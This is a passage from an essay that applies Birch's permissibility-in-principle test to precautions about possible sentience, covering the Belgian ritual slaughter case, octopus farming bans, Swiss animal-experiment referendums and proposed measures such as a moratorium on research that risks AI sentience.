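The Strasbourg ruling has had a mixed reception. According to the New Law Journal's *Strasbourg’s silence on ritual slaughter sparks outrage* (2025), the barrister Graham Zellick argues that the new meaning of "public morals" undermines religious freedom and sets a dangerous precedent. The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *The Unkindest Cut of All?* faults the court for not engaging properly with Europe's guarantees of that freedom. *Religious Slaughtering, a Stunning Matter* welcomes the earlier EU ruling as a step towards better animal welfare but finds parts of the ruling's argument poorly thought out.

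The Jewish applicants raised what may be the most serious objection, which is that if "morals" means the views of people who care about animals, one part of the population can use its views to deny another part an essential religious practice. This should trouble anyone who wants a fixed right to protect minorities from a panel's majority. The court cited the nearly unanimous votes as evidence of shared morals, which made the size of the majority a reason for allowing the restriction. It did say that a state's discretion has limits, but a qualified right still gives a minority much less security than an absolute one.

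The ruling also makes it harder to separate the legal half of Birch's test from the moral half. The lawyers are supposed to rule first, but a restriction on religion for the sake of animals is lawful only if enough people regard the animals' welfare as a moral matter. Belgium could show this for sheep and cattle, but a government that restricted a religious practice to protect insects might find it much harder to show. A panel's vote could be some of the best evidence that people regard insect welfare as a moral matter.

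It is also unclear how the court would treat animals that may not be sentient, because it has not said whether a realistic possibility of suffering would be enough. In the Belgian case, nobody doubted that sheep can suffer, and the judges relied on a scientific consensus about stunning. That consensus is open to challenge. The European Food Safety Authority concluded in 2004 that animals should always be stunned, but *Food Standards Agency says ‘no clear evidence’ non-stun slaughter is worse* (Wood, 2026) describes a UK government report that found no clear evidence that slaughter without stunning is worse for animals. If the evidence changed, the same ban might no longer be proportionate.

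A state that is allowed to require stunning before slaughter is not obliged to do so. Apelblat (2026) reports in *GAIA protests against slaughter without stunning in Brussels* that the Brussels region still exempted ritual slaughter in September 2026. Some of its politicians cited religious freedom and others feared losing votes. Shrivastava (2026) reports in *Supreme Court Dismisses PIL Seeking Ban On Animal Sacrifices For Religious Rituals* that India's Supreme Court dismissed a petition in November 2026 to ban killing animals in the name of religion. A court could reasonably refuse to impose a ban itself, as the Indian petitioners wanted, and still allow one chosen by elected lawmakers, as in Belgium.

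### The right to life and forgone research

The right to life is also more qualified than its place on the list suggests. Birch notes that national laws do not always treat intentional killing by police officers or soldiers as a violation. The treaty forbids depriving people of life "arbitrarily", and it does not abolish the death penalty. States can commit to abolition by joining a separate protocol. The UN Human Rights Committee insists that capital trials must be fair even in an emergency, which suggests that the treaty does not forbid every execution.

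For precautions, it matters more whether a state violates the right to life when it lets people die. Suppose a government restricts experiments on neural organoids in case they can suffer, and the restriction delays an epilepsy drug by ten years. Some people will probably die who would otherwise have lived. Birch thinks this violates nobody's right to life. He points out that in a pandemic some people will foreseeably die whatever the government decides. A government may therefore intentionally allow a certain number of deaths without intentionally killing anybody.

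There is a good reason not to treat delaying a possible cure as a violation of the right to life. A state can always comply with a ban on arbitrary killing, but no state could comply with a duty to prevent every death that more research might have prevented. It would violate the right whenever it spent money on schools instead of laboratories. Such a duty would also rule out most limits on animal research and many rules that protect human volunteers. A government must be able to respect an absolute right in every situation, so the right has to be fairly narrow.

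But the distinction between killing and letting die does not settle every case, because a state can also violate rights by failing to protect people. In *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, Reed (2026), president of the UK Supreme Court, recalls a case about children abused by a relative. Whether the state had violated their rights to privacy and to freedom from inhuman treatment depended on whether the criminal law, social services and the courts had protected them well enough. Courts reason similarly about the right to life when the authorities know that someone is in danger.

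Suppose the only treatment for a fatal disease came from live crabs, and a proposed ban on using crabs would take it away from a thousand patients. The patients are identifiable, the danger to them is immediate, and the government's ban would cause it. This is much closer to a rights violation than delaying a drug that nobody has yet invented, and competent lawyers might well disagree about it. Birch's argument is convincing for research whose benefits are distant and uncertain, but he should not extend it to every precaution that would lead to deaths. Even where a precaution violates no right, the panel should count the expected deaths among its harms when it reaches the third test.

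### Rights that states may restrict

Most precautions will affect rights that nobody considers absolute. Reed gives freedom from torture as an example of a right the European Convention expresses in absolute terms. He lists the rights to private and family life, freedom of expression, and freedom of thought, conscience and religion as expressly qualified, whereas Birch puts religious freedom in the absolute category.

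These rights come from different treaties. The Covenant has no general right to property, but a protocol to the European Convention protects property while letting states control its use when this serves the general interest. States that join the Covenant's companion treaty on economic, social and cultural rights agree to respect the freedom needed for scientific research, but they may limit it by law to promote the general welfare. The table below applies the repaired version of Birch's list to some invented proposals.

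| Proposal | Right affected | Result of the legal half |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment on unresponsive patients without consent | Freedom from such experiments | Removed |
| Imprison people for believing that crabs feel nothing | Freedom of thought | Removed |
| Require stunning at ritual slaughter | Freedom to manifest religion | Goes to the panel |
| Search homes for live lobsters | Privacy | Goes to the panel |
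| Close farms that cut off shrimps' eyestalks | Property | Goes to the panel |
| Forbid scientists to publish octopus-farming methods | Expression and scientific freedom | Goes to the panel |

Some of the last four would be easier to defend in court than others. According to Reed, the Strasbourg court gives states much more freedom to set economic policy than to restrict political debate. A government could therefore close the shrimp farms more easily than it could stop the farmers from campaigning against the closure.

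To decide whether a restriction is proportionate, UK judges ask four questions. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a right? Is the measure rationally connected to that objective? Could a less intrusive measure have been used without unacceptably compromising the objective? And do the effects on people's rights outweigh the measure's likely contribution to the objective? Reed explains that the fourth question is essential because the first three depend on the law's purpose, and judges take full account of how badly the measure affects people only when they answer the fourth.

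Birch has no separate test like the fourth question, whether the burden is too great for what the measure would achieve. His reasonable necessity test resembles the third question, but under it a panel that accepts very little risk may have to treat even a severe burden as necessary, as with the pesticide ban. Such a ban would pass all four of Birch's tests unless the consistency test ruled it out. A UK judge would still ask the fourth question, so a measure that is proportionate by Birch's tests could still be unlawful. The lawyers should therefore check the panel's recommendations again at the end.

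A lawful measure could also fail Birch's third test because a gentler one would have been enough. In the Belgian case, two judges wrote separately that a state does not generally have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work. It only has to stay within its margin of discretion. They cited a 2021 judgment in which the court upheld compulsory vaccination in the Czech Republic without requiring the least prescriptive policy.

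The consistency test could be stricter than the law too. The Belgian decrees exempted hunters and anglers, and the applicants complained that people with a hobby were treated better than people following their religion. The judges replied that nobody can hunt an animal that is already stunned and that the conditions of hunting are very different from those of slaughter. That defeated the discrimination claim, but a panel could still ask why a region that wants to end avoidable suffering allows it for sport.

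### The lawyers' veto

Birch gives lawyers a veto, although he designed citizens' panels to prevent what he calls a "tyranny of expert values". The veto is easiest to defend for plain violations. When a lawyer says that a plan involves torture, the lawyer is applying a decision that states made when they joined the treaty, rather than a personal opinion of torture.

Proportionality is different because it requires judging how much a right and an objective matter. Belgium's history shows how an early veto could go wrong. In 2006 the Conseil d'État, which advises Belgian lawmakers on draft laws, found that a bill to end the religious exemption would interfere disproportionately with freedom of religion. In 2017 it said the same about two Walloon drafts, which it considered incompatible with the European Convention. The EU court's legal adviser, Advocate General Hogan, also took a different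 view from the one the judges adopted in 2020. If Birch's panel had met in Wallonia in 2017 and its lawyers had followed the Conseil d'État, they might have told the panel that ending the exemption was impermissible.

The drafts that the Conseil d'État rejected simply removed the exemption, whereas the final decrees required reversible stunning. Its advice probably improved the law. Discussion continued after it told the Flemish parliament in 2016 to look for a balanced solution. A minister appointed an independent intermediary, who consulted Jewish and Muslim organisations, slaughterhouses and animal welfare groups, and then recommended reversible stunning.

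Birch's lawyers could work in the same way. They would publish their reasons for removing an option, and when they were unsure whether one was lawful, they would give the panel a written opinion and suggest changes that might make it lawful. Reed offers some support for this division of labour. He says that proportionality is a question of law, but that lawmakers should assess it first and courts should give the lawmakers' view appropriate weight. The European Court of Human Rights gave Belgium credit for a long and careful debate. A panel's public comparison of several options could help a government show the same care, but an early veto would leave no record of such a comparison.

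Even the absolute rights would leave some discretion. Suppose a government wanted to conscript people to weed crops by hand so that farmers could stop spraying insects. The Covenant's ban on servitude is non-derogable, but its separate ban on forced labour is derogable and has exceptions for some kinds of compulsory service. Whether the plan is ruled out from the start could therefore depend on which of the two a lawyer considers it to be.

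## Whether sweeping bans fail at the first step

The permissibility-in-principle test removes measures before anyone compares them. Birch expects panels to reject a ban on driving or on all pesticides only after this test, but he thinks a complete ban on octopus farming would be proportionate.

| Ban | Birch's view | Test that decides |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | Panels are unlikely to approve it | Reasonable necessity |
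| All pesticides | Panels are unlikely to approve it | Reasonable necessity |
| All new farming of invertebrates | Probably disproportionate | Consistency |
| All organoid research | "Excessive and disproportionate" | Probably reasonable necessity |
| All octopus farming | Proportionate | Passes all four |

Birch doesn't say which test a ban on all organoid research would fail. He presumably means reasonable necessity, since he explains that test as a debate about "excessiveness".

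### Driving and pesticides

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments ordered people to stay at home, so it is easy to imagine circumstances in which a state could rightly stop most driving. A driving ban can therefore pass the first test on the strict reading. The problem is that it would burden people heavily to protect the insects their cars hit. The ban would also be hard to defend under the consistency test. Birch points out that driving at all means tolerating a risk of injury, and a panel that banned cars to protect insects would have to explain why the country had never banned them to protect people.

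Birch describes the European Union's 2018 decision to ban three insecticides from the neonicotinoid class because of credible links to the collapse of bee colonies. The EU could have banned the whole class, or every synthetic pesticide, but policy-makers thought this would be excessive for the threat they had identified. Birch doesn't say whether they were right, and he allows that ordinary citizens might have wanted stronger measures. He uses the case to show that debate at the reasonable necessity test should be about whether banning fewer products would do enough.

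A panel concerned with insect suffering would find that question much harder. Birch complains of "a frustrating lack of evidence" about which pesticides kill insects more humanely, so the panel could not simply ban the cruellest ones. This makes his prediction that it would reject a total ban less secure than it looks. A total ban is unnecessary if a less restrictive measure would be adequate, but nobody yet knows which measure would be. The panel would have to fund research first, or decide that it can accept a fairly high risk to sprayed insects. Birch is probably right about the vote, but the panel might reject a total ban because it would harm people too much, not because it had found another way to protect the insects.

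### New farms and organoids

Farmers rear roughly 200 to 500 billion shrimps a year, and companies are starting to farm insects on a large scale. Birch considers whether governments should ban every attempt to farm a new sentience candidate or investigation priority. He objects that most people accept farming mammals and birds when it meets certain welfare standards. Someone who accepts chicken farms on those terms cannot consistently forbid a cricket farm that would meet equivalent standards. Birch recognises that this argument has no force against people who think chicken farming is wrong too.

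Birch would require a licence instead. The company would have to follow a code of good practice and allow inspections. Where no code existed, the licensing authority, not the company, would choose the experts to write one. Critics may say this will drive innovative companies abroad. Birch replies that governments should encourage innovation selectively, and he doesn't see the loss of ethically risky innovation as a good reason to avoid licensing.

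For some companies, a licensing requirement would amount to a ban. In Birch's example, experts tell a shrimp breeder to stop cutting off the animals' eyestalks, and the breeder says this would put the company out of business. Unlike a ban, though, licensing would still allow other breeders to operate if they can do without the practice.

Birch objects to a ban on all organoid research because it would ignore the potential of organoids to replace animals in experiments. Kidney organoids, which nobody thinks might suffer, let researchers study human tissue instead of rats' kidneys. Banning them would prevent no suffering and might prolong experiments on animals that certainly can suffer.

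Birch thinks a targeted ban on creating certain neural organoids, whether temporary or indefinite, may be proportionate, because researchers could still do a great deal of valuable work on simpler ones. The ban would cover organoids that have a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, or an artificial substitute that does the same job. He proposes that these should count as sentience candidates. Organoids had neither feature when he wrote, though he warned that the science was moving fast. Another option is to license the research under rules like those for animal experiments.

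Even the targeted ban would have to pass the consistency test. If scientists may experiment on mice, which are sentient beyond reasonable doubt, a panel needs a reason to forbid experiments on an organoid that is only possibly sentient. Birch says a blanket preference for whole animals over possibly sentient organoids is unwarranted. This seems to favour licensing, at least where an organoid would replace a mouse.

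### Octopus farming

Octopuses are mostly solitary, and they tend to attack one another when kept together. They injure their soft skin easily, and under stress some eat their own arms. Aquariums give each octopus its own tank, with shelter and things to explore, and Birch thinks an honest code of practice would have to require the same of a farm. No farm could make money that way. Octopuses also eat other animals, so farming them is a poor way to produce more protein.

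The consistency argument that protects cricket farms therefore doesn't protect octopus farms. Birch holds both kinds of farm to the standards people expect for vertebrates, and he thinks it very unlikely that an octopus farm could meet them.

A ban may be unnecessary, because a strict licence would keep out bad farms while still allowing a good one if anybody invented it. But if no farm could qualify for the licence, a ban burdens companies hardly more than the licence would. It also prevents an industry from becoming established and then defending its methods on the grounds that nobody has proved they cause suffering. This case for a ban is reasonable, but it assumes that nobody will find a humane method.

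Washington was the first US state to ban octopus farming. Its governor signed the ban on 13 March 2024, to take effect on 6 June, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Octopus Farming Ban (Washington)*. The same charity co-sponsored California's law, and its *Octopus Farming Ban (California)* (2024) reports that the governor signed it on 27 September 2024, to apply from 1 January 2025. California also became the first state to ban the sale of farmed octopus. The state senate passed the bill unanimously, according to SeafoodSource's *California becomes second US state to ban octopus farming*. *California Governor Signs Octopus Farming Ban into Law* (2024) reports that legislators have introduced similar bills in Hawaii and the US Senate.

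The best-known plan for a commercial octopus farm, in the Canary Islands, has since been dropped (Ohlemeier 2026, *Plans for World's First Commercial Octopus Farm Have been Abandoned*). The campaign group Compassion in World Farming says in *Stop octopus farming and the expansion of carnivorous aquaculture* that the company, Nueva Pescanova, announced this in July 2026, but that there are reports of possible projects elsewhere in Spain and in Japan and Mexico.

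Campaigners now want wider bans. On 8 October 2026, a group of organisations wrote to two European commissioners asking the EU to ban octopus farms and the sale of octopus from farms outside the EU (*NGOs call for an EU ban on octopus farming*, 2026). In Colombia, a senator has proposed a ban on intensive farming of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and on imports from such farms. According to the advocacy newsletter Herbivore Club (*Colombia Wants to Ban an Industry Before It Starts*, 2026), the bill cites a Mexican operation with 52% mortality, 30% of it attributed to cannibalism. The figures come from supporters of a ban, but they fit Birch's account of what happens when octopuses live close together.

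### How large a ban is

Whether a ban counts as sweeping depends on the range of activity it is compared with. California's ban prohibits all octopus farming in the state but barely affects animal farming as a whole. Likewise, a ban on organoids with working brainstems would prohibit all such organoids but restrict only a small part of organoid research.

This is a problem for anyone who wants the first test to catch sweeping bans. If panel members voted on how drastic a ban sounded, whoever worded the shortlist could influence the result. It would be better to ask who would have to stop doing what. In most places, a ban on octopus farming wouldn't close any farms, and people could still eat octopus caught at sea. The organisations that wrote to the EU argued for an import ban partly to protect European fishers from unfair competition. A pesticide ban would affect nearly every farmer and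 everyone who buys food, however narrowly someone described it.

A narrow description can also hide a proposal's broader aims. The letter to the EU asks for an octopus ban, but its signatories also want to stop aquaculture from expanding to any new carnivorous species, and they criticise the existing farming of Atlantic bluefin tuna, each of which can eat up to 3,000 kilograms of wild fish. A series of small bans could add up to a large one that no panel had discussed as a whole.

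Birch has a similar worry about research on human embryos, which UK law forbids beyond 14 days of development. Supporters of the research now want a later limit, such as 28 days. Birch fears that many extensions, each too minor to alarm the public, could lead to a result that people would have refused if it had been proposed all at once. He wants an open debate about where such changes would eventually lead, and a series of small restrictions that he favours calls for the same debate. His own argument against octopus farming relies mainly on how octopuses live, so a panel could accept it without committing itself to closing chicken farms.

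### When a ban might fail the moral half

Bans that would change how nearly everyone lives are the most likely to fail the moral half of the test. Lafont's law requiring everyone to be vegan is a good example, though she and Birch use it to discuss a different problem, which is what should happen if a panel supports the law but most of the country remains unconvinced. If the government enacts it anyway, people must obey a law whose reasons they have neither heard nor accepted. If the government holds a referendum or leaves the decision to parliament, voters and politicians will follow existing public opinion, and the panel will have achieved nothing.

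Birch thinks the objection is powerful but depends on the law being so radical that deferring to a panel about it would "never be appropriate". He wants panels to decide only which precautions are proportionate.

This reply concerns what politicians should do with a panel's recommendation. It leaves open which of the four tests a vegan law would fail, and Lafont's panel would presumably approve the law, since she supposes its members have been persuaded. On the strict reading, the law should certainly pass the first test. In a severe famine, for instance, a government might be right to stop people raising animals on grain that humans could eat.

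On the contextual reading, the law would probably never reach the second test. A random sample of a mostly meat-eating country would consist mostly of meat-eaters, and they would vote on permissibility before the days of discussion in which Lafont's panel presumably changed its mind. The early vote would avoid the conflict she describes, but only because it would take place before anyone had time to be persuaded.

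Birch has a better remedy when a panel's recommendation clashes with the rest of society. If an elected government cannot carry it out without breaking a core promise (his example is a moratorium on AI), he proposes a referendum as a last resort. A serious national debate would come first, and the public could still reject the ban after hearing the case for it.

### Switzerland's two votes

Switzerland holds such referendums regularly, and on 13 February 2022 its voters rejected two proposals about animals. Swiss citizens can put a constitutional change to a vote by collecting enough signatures, but the authorities first check that the proposal is legally valid. International IDEA's *Issues excluded from being the subject of an initiative at the national level* quotes the rule for national initiatives, which requires Parliament to declare an initiative wholly or partly invalid if it infringes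 mandatory provisions of international law or fails certain requirements of form and subject matter.

One of the proposals, which applied only to the canton of Basel-Stadt, would have given non-human primates rights to life and to physical and mental integrity under the cantonal constitution. Blattner and Fasel (2021), who helped draft it and advised its supporters, describe the three-year legal dispute over it in *The Swiss Primate Case*. The cantonal parliament declared the initiative invalid in 2018, and a cantonal court overruled the parliament the next year.

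Six people then appealed to Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court, which dismissed their appeal on 16 September 2020. The court explained in a press release, *Baselstädtische Initiative "Grundrechte für Primaten" ist gültig* (2020), that an initiative is valid if it can be read in a way that is not clearly unlawful, a principle it called "in dubio pro populo" ("when in doubt, for the people"). It also said that cantons may go beyond the rights in the federal constitution, and that special rights for primates did not threaten the basic distinction between animal rights and human rights.

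Birch's lawyers could usefully adopt the same principle. Basel's parliament would have prevented the vote on legal grounds that two courts later rejected.

The court also made clear that the initiative would directly bind only cantonal and municipal bodies, which apparently kept no primates. It would not directly bind private research laboratories or Basel's zoo, which is a private company. Voters still rejected the proposal, with 38,150 against (74.74%) and 12,895 in favour (25.26%) on a turnout of 50.97%, according to the official count in Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Kantonale Abstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022).

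The second proposal was national and much broader. It would have banned all experiments on animals and humans, except first uses of a treatment that were overwhelmingly in the interest of the patient or animal concerned. It would also have banned imports of new products developed through animal experiments, including medicines. The Swiss government argued that this would conflict with international obligations, for example towards the EU (Stahl 2023, *Allgemeines Tier- und Menschenversuchsverbot scheitert deutlich*). The initiative still went to a vote. No member of either chamber of parliament had voted for it.

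The Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 13. Februar 2022* (2022) records 499,485 votes in favour and 1,895,061 (79.1%) against, with every canton opposed. In Basel-Stadt, 20.0% voted for the national ban, so the canton's voters were only slightly more willing to grant primates rights that would change almost nothing than to end animal experiments throughout the country.

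Both proposals were legally admissible, and voters rejected both. A panel following Birch could reach the same result, with the lawyers allowing a ban to be considered and the members rejecting it. But Swiss voters answer a single question about the whole proposal, so the results alone don't show which of Birch's tests each proposal would have failed.

gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse Februar 2022* (2022), a survey of 3,168 eligible voters, gives some indication of why people voted against the national ban. Among No voters, 41% gave reasons to do with research in Switzerland, most often that the experiments are essential, and 32% gave reasons that the researchers grouped under medical care. Among all who voted, 71% agreed that animal experiments in Switzerland were already limited to what was absolutely necessary for new treatments. Birch leaves these kinds of consideration for the reasonable necessity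 test.

The moral principle behind the ban had much more support than the ban itself. In the survey, 46% of voters agreed that humans may not simply decide over the lives of other living beings, while 43% disagreed. Even among No voters, 37% agreed. A panel that screened out the ban as contrary to shared values would have misread many of these No voters, who seem to have shared some of the values behind the ban but objected to its consequences.

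The primate vote is harder to interpret because the survey did not cover it. The initiative would have imposed hardly any direct burden, as voters could read in the Kanton Basel-Stadt voting booklet. Some voters may have rejected the idea of fundamental rights for animals, an objection that belongs to the moral half of the first test. Others may have thought the change pointless, or expected it to lead to restrictions on Basel's drug companies later. Sentience's *Cantonal initiative "Basic rights for primates"* says that the initiative suffered from sharing a date with the national ban, which made people more critical of improving the status of animals. The campaigners who wrote it may be right, though they have an obvious reason to prefer this explanation.

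### Values that may change

A panel that judges a ban by people's current values may protect a practice that later generations will condemn. The same problem could have arisen over women's suffrage in Switzerland, where male voters refused women the vote in national elections in 1959 and granted it only in 1971. A panel that truly represented the 1959 electorate could have correctly found women's suffrage too far from shared values and ruled it out.

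Birch addresses this danger in his consistency test. The EU wants precautions to be consistent with its earlier policies, but he thinks a fixed rule of that kind builds in a conservative bias, so his test lets a panel justify a break with past policy. The moral half of the first test has no such provision, and on the contextual reading a proposal could fail simply for being unfamiliar.

But shared values do not always favour existing practice. In the 1980s many surgeons did not routinely use anaesthesia when operating on newborn babies. When the public found out, a campaign changed this, and later evidence supported the change. Most people already objected to hurting babies and had not known what was happening, so their values did not have to improve first. Much of the harm to animals may be similar. Someone who has never thought about how restaurants kill crabs may object once they do, without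 any change in their values.

The Swiss record is less encouraging. Swissinfo reports that voters had already rejected bans on animal experiments in 1985, 1992 and 1993, and according to Stahl the 2022 defeat was clearer than any of those. Nearly four decades of debate did not bring a total ban any closer. This may mean the ban is a bad idea. Nobody in 2022 could know what people will value in 2060, and some of today's campaigns will look foolish by then.

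A panel's judgments will reflect its own time, but it can make its mistakes easier to correct. The simplest way is to use the strict reading, which keeps an unpopular ban under consideration if credible circumstances could justify it. Members could also record whether they object to the ban itself or to its likely effects. Objections to the effects would then go to the later tests, where experts can say whether those effects are realistic. In the Swiss case, experts could have told a panel whether animal experiments were limited to what was necessary, instead of leaving 71% of voters to assume they were.

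Another possibility is to make exclusion harder. If removing an option on moral grounds required two-thirds of a 150-person panel, 51 members could keep it under discussion. A panel that mirrored Basel's vote would have only about 38 supporters of primate rights, too few to block removal on their own. But a person can oppose a measure and still think it should be discussed, so enough opponents might join them to keep the proposal under discussion.

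The panel could also ask for something between a total ban and no change. Left-wing and green-liberal members of the Swiss parliament wanted to offer voters a milder alternative to the ban on experiments, but parliament did not adopt one. The health minister pointed to a new national programme of research into replacing, reducing and refining animal experiments. Someone who thinks animals suffer too much in laboratories but also wants new medicines might well have voted for a stronger version of that programme.

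A panel's rejection of a ban need not be permanent. Birch prefers panels to referendums partly because a society should revisit these questions whenever important new evidence appears, and it cannot keep holding referendums on them. When a panel excludes a ban, it could name the evidence that would justify reconsidering it, such as a reliable substitute for a particular animal test or a way to grow crops cheaply without insecticide. A later panel would then have a reason to reopen the question even if public opinion had not changed.

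## What the test implies for drastic responses to possible AI sentience

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a global ban until 2050 on all research that aims to create artificial experience or knowingly risks creating it. From 2018 to 2020 he had worked in an expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and he was frustrated that people dismissed long-term risks as science fiction. One of those risks was a "suffering explosion", in which humans create vast numbers of AI systems that lead miserable lives. We might not notice that they could suffer, or we might know and carry on because social norms allowed it.

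Birch compares this with industrial chicken farming. Someone who could go back to the 1950s might want to stop companies from breeding the very fast-growing chickens that now live in large warehouses. A ban would have been much easier then, before there was a large industry to close.

Birch thinks Metzinger's moratorium should be "on the table as an option worthy of discussion". He doesn't formally apply the permissibility-in-principle test to it, but the test is meant to identify the measures that deserve discussion, so he presumably thinks the moratorium passes.

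### What a moratorium would cover

Birch finds it hard to say which research the ban should cover. Metzinger's word "knowingly" would exempt most of the AI industry, because most AI researchers don't believe they risk creating sentience. Birch also doubts that the exemption is justified, since a drunk driver who believes he is driving safely is still reckless. But if the ban covered people who took the risk unknowingly, somebody would have to specify which research is risky, and nobody understands sentience well enough to do that.

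One option is to ban only work with a clear path to producing a sentience candidate, such as copying an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron, evolving virtual nervous systems, or deliberately building a simple version of whatever a leading theory says consciousness requires. Birch points out that such a ban would, oddly, cover some very simple programs that their designers consider far too basic to feel anything, but not the large language models that have led people to argue about AI sentience. If the ban were extended to language models and other systems with the same basic design, it would cover almost the whole industry.

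*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska et al., 2024) makes the narrower recommendation that nobody should intentionally build conscious AI, on the grounds that the benefits are speculative and the risks significant. That reasoning seems right for a ban that depends on intention, because a language model may be just as useful if it feels nothing. However, such a ban would do little to stop a company from creating suffering by accident.

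On the strict reading, the differences between versions of the ban hardly matter at the first test, because even the widest ban could be justified in some credible circumstances. But they matter a great deal later, so the shortlist should include several versions. Otherwise the panel could end up like the Canberra jury, which accepted a vaccine mandate in general and then rejected every penalty for breaking it.

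A national panel also cannot impose a global ban, so officials might leave the moratorium off the shortlist as infeasible. The panel would then never apply the first test to it. Officials could avoid this by offering versions that a single government can carry out, such as a national ban or a commitment to seek a treaty.

### Licensing and the run-ahead principle

The main objection to the moratorium, according to Birch, is that it goes beyond what is reasonably necessary. A ban that covered language models would give up immense commercial value. Even a narrow ban would have costs, because scientists could learn a lot about living nervous systems from artificial copies, and might one day experiment on the copies instead of on animals. (Birch adds that the copies would need protection too.)

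Birch considers a more moderate plan from the philosopher Susan Schneider, in which developers would regularly test sophisticated AI systems for consciousness. Any system that was conscious, or that there was some reason to think was conscious, would get the same legal protection as other sentient beings. Birch sees two difficulties. First, no adequate test exists for language models, because they learn from human writing and can imitate the behaviour that would otherwise count as evidence. Second, equal protection would do little for AI systems in a country whose laws don't protect laboratory rats.

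Birch's own proposal is to extend the kind of licensing he wants for new farms to companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of doing so. He tentatively suggests that the code of good practice should require companies to:

- justify the work to an independent panel
- publish at once any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal
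- disclose how many artificial sentience candidates they are producing, and of what kinds

Technology companies tend to resist this much openness. Birch replies that UK scientists already have to explain their animal experiments to independent reviewers, who must keep the details confidential. He admits that deciding who needs a licence is no easier than deciding whom a moratorium should cover, but thinks a wide scope does less harm when the requirement is moderate.

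Licensing makes a moratorium unnecessary only if it reduces the risk enough, and this is less clear than Birch's discussion might suggest. The code would tell companies to report signs of sentience. But if nobody can distinguish real signs from imitated ones, experts could say little about how much suffering the code would prevent. Birch himself thinks some kind of moratorium is probably the safest way to remove the risk. If the panel would accept only a very small risk, the moratorium could therefore be the only adequate option, and the panel could hardly call it excessive.

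Metzinger would impose the ban first and work out the codes of practice afterwards. Birch calls this a difficult judgement and leans the other way because he thinks the research has significant benefits. His preference seems reasonable if the panel can tolerate a fair amount of risk, or if experts are at least moderately confident that licences would work. Metzinger's order looks better the less confident they are.

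When Birch wrote the book, he thought that no AI system was yet a sentience candidate, although he considered language models an investigation priority. He nevertheless wants governments to act early, because the first artificial sentience candidate might arrive suddenly, as the atomic bomb did for everyone outside the Manhattan Project. Under his run-ahead principle, regulation at any given time should go further than would be proportionate to the risks of current technology, and should take account of where the technology could credibly go. The principle doesn't specify how strict the rules should be.

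The run-ahead principle fits the strict reading of the first test better than the contextual one. A panel using the contextual reading might exclude a moratorium because today's systems do not justify one, and might then have to meet again in a hurry after a breakthrough. A panel using the strict reading would ask whether a moratorium could be justified in any future that experts find credible, which is close to what the principle already requires it to consider.

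If a panel recommended a moratorium to a government elected on a promise to build up the AI industry, the matter might go to a referendum, which Birch proposes as a last resort. The public could vote on the moratorium only if it had not been ruled out in the panel's first vote, so members should not treat a clash with government policy as a sign that a measure is morally impermissible.

### Seven measures at the first test

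Birch discusses only the moratorium in detail, but his test can be applied to other drastic measures. The table uses the repaired version of his list of rights and, for the moral half, the strict reading.

| Measure | Right affected | Legal half | Moral half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on research that risks AI sentience | Scientific freedom, property | Goes forward | Passes |
| Closing existing AI services | Property, access to information | Goes forward | Passes |
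| Legal personhood for AI | None directly | Goes forward | Probably passes, but some members may object on principle |
| Prohibition on deleting models | Property, privacy | Goes forward | Passes |
| Compulsory inspection of laboratories | Privacy, property | Goes forward | Passes |
| Punishing people for their beliefs about AI sentience | Freedom of thought | Fails | Not reached |
| Experiments on humans without consent, to study consciousness | Freedom from such experiments | Fails | Not reached |

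A government that closed existing services would need to be more careful than one that only stopped new research. If a hospital relied on an AI system to treat patients, switching off the system could put identifiable people in immediate danger, and lawyers might disagree about whether this violated their right to life. Officials could avoid the problem by exempting such services or closing them gradually.

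A prohibition on deleting models could be right in some credible circumstances, because a model might be a being with an interest in continuing to exist. It seems strange if one thinks of a model only as a computer file. The prohibition could conflict with privacy, because a model can memorise personal information that somebody has a legal right to erase. It could also stop a company from destroying a dangerous model. The panel might prefer a rule that let companies store a model without running it.

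Giving AI systems legal personhood would not take away any human's right to recognition as a person before the law, just as humans kept that right when the law began to treat companies as legal persons. The lawyers would have reason to object only if the plan had some further effect, such as leaving people injured by an AI system with nobody to sue.

A law that punished people for believing that chatbots have feelings, or that they don't, would violate freedom of thought. Forbidding companies to advertise a chatbot as having real feelings would instead restrict freedom of expression, which is a qualified right.

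The lawyers would remove experiments on prisoners' brains even though this research might help to prevent suffering in billions of AI systems. It might help because theories of consciousness come largely from research on humans, and Birch hopes to learn from these theories what to look for inside an AI system, since its behaviour can mislead us. Researchers could do the same work with volunteers, if they could find people willing to accept the risks.

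The legal half thus excludes very little that AI companies might fear. It also does not protect the AI systems. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, points out that a test for unpleasant states may have to produce those states, and so may cause the suffering it is meant to detect. If officials proposed such tests as a precaution, the lawyers would allow them, as they would allow the painful experiments on octopuses.

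### What surveys suggest about shared values

Because five of the seven measures pass the legal half, the public's values matter a great deal. The best evidence about these values comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began in 2021. That year, 58% of respondents supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", while the median prediction on the forecasting website Metaculus had been 24%.

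*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the results of the third wave, from November and December 2024. The survey covered 1,099 adults whom the polling company Ipsos had recruited to match the US population in age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 66%, up from 62% in the paper's figures for 2023. Another published figure for 2023 is 69%, perhaps because the project ran two surveys. The percentages exclude people who said they had no opinion.

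Fewer people support legal rights for sentient AI. The figure was 37% in 2021, well above the forecasters' median prediction of 15%, and 38% in 2023. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) reports that the institute ran another survey wave in 2025 but gives no results from it.

If a panel of 150 mirrored the 2024 sample, about 99 members would support a ban on sentient AI. Such a panel seems very unlikely to vote to remove a moratorium at the first test as contrary to shared values. If the panel instead matched the 2023 figure for legal rights, about 57 members would support those rights, so a simple majority could remove AI personhood. If removal required two-thirds of the votes, as in the safeguard suggested earlier, those 57 would be enough to keep it under discussion.

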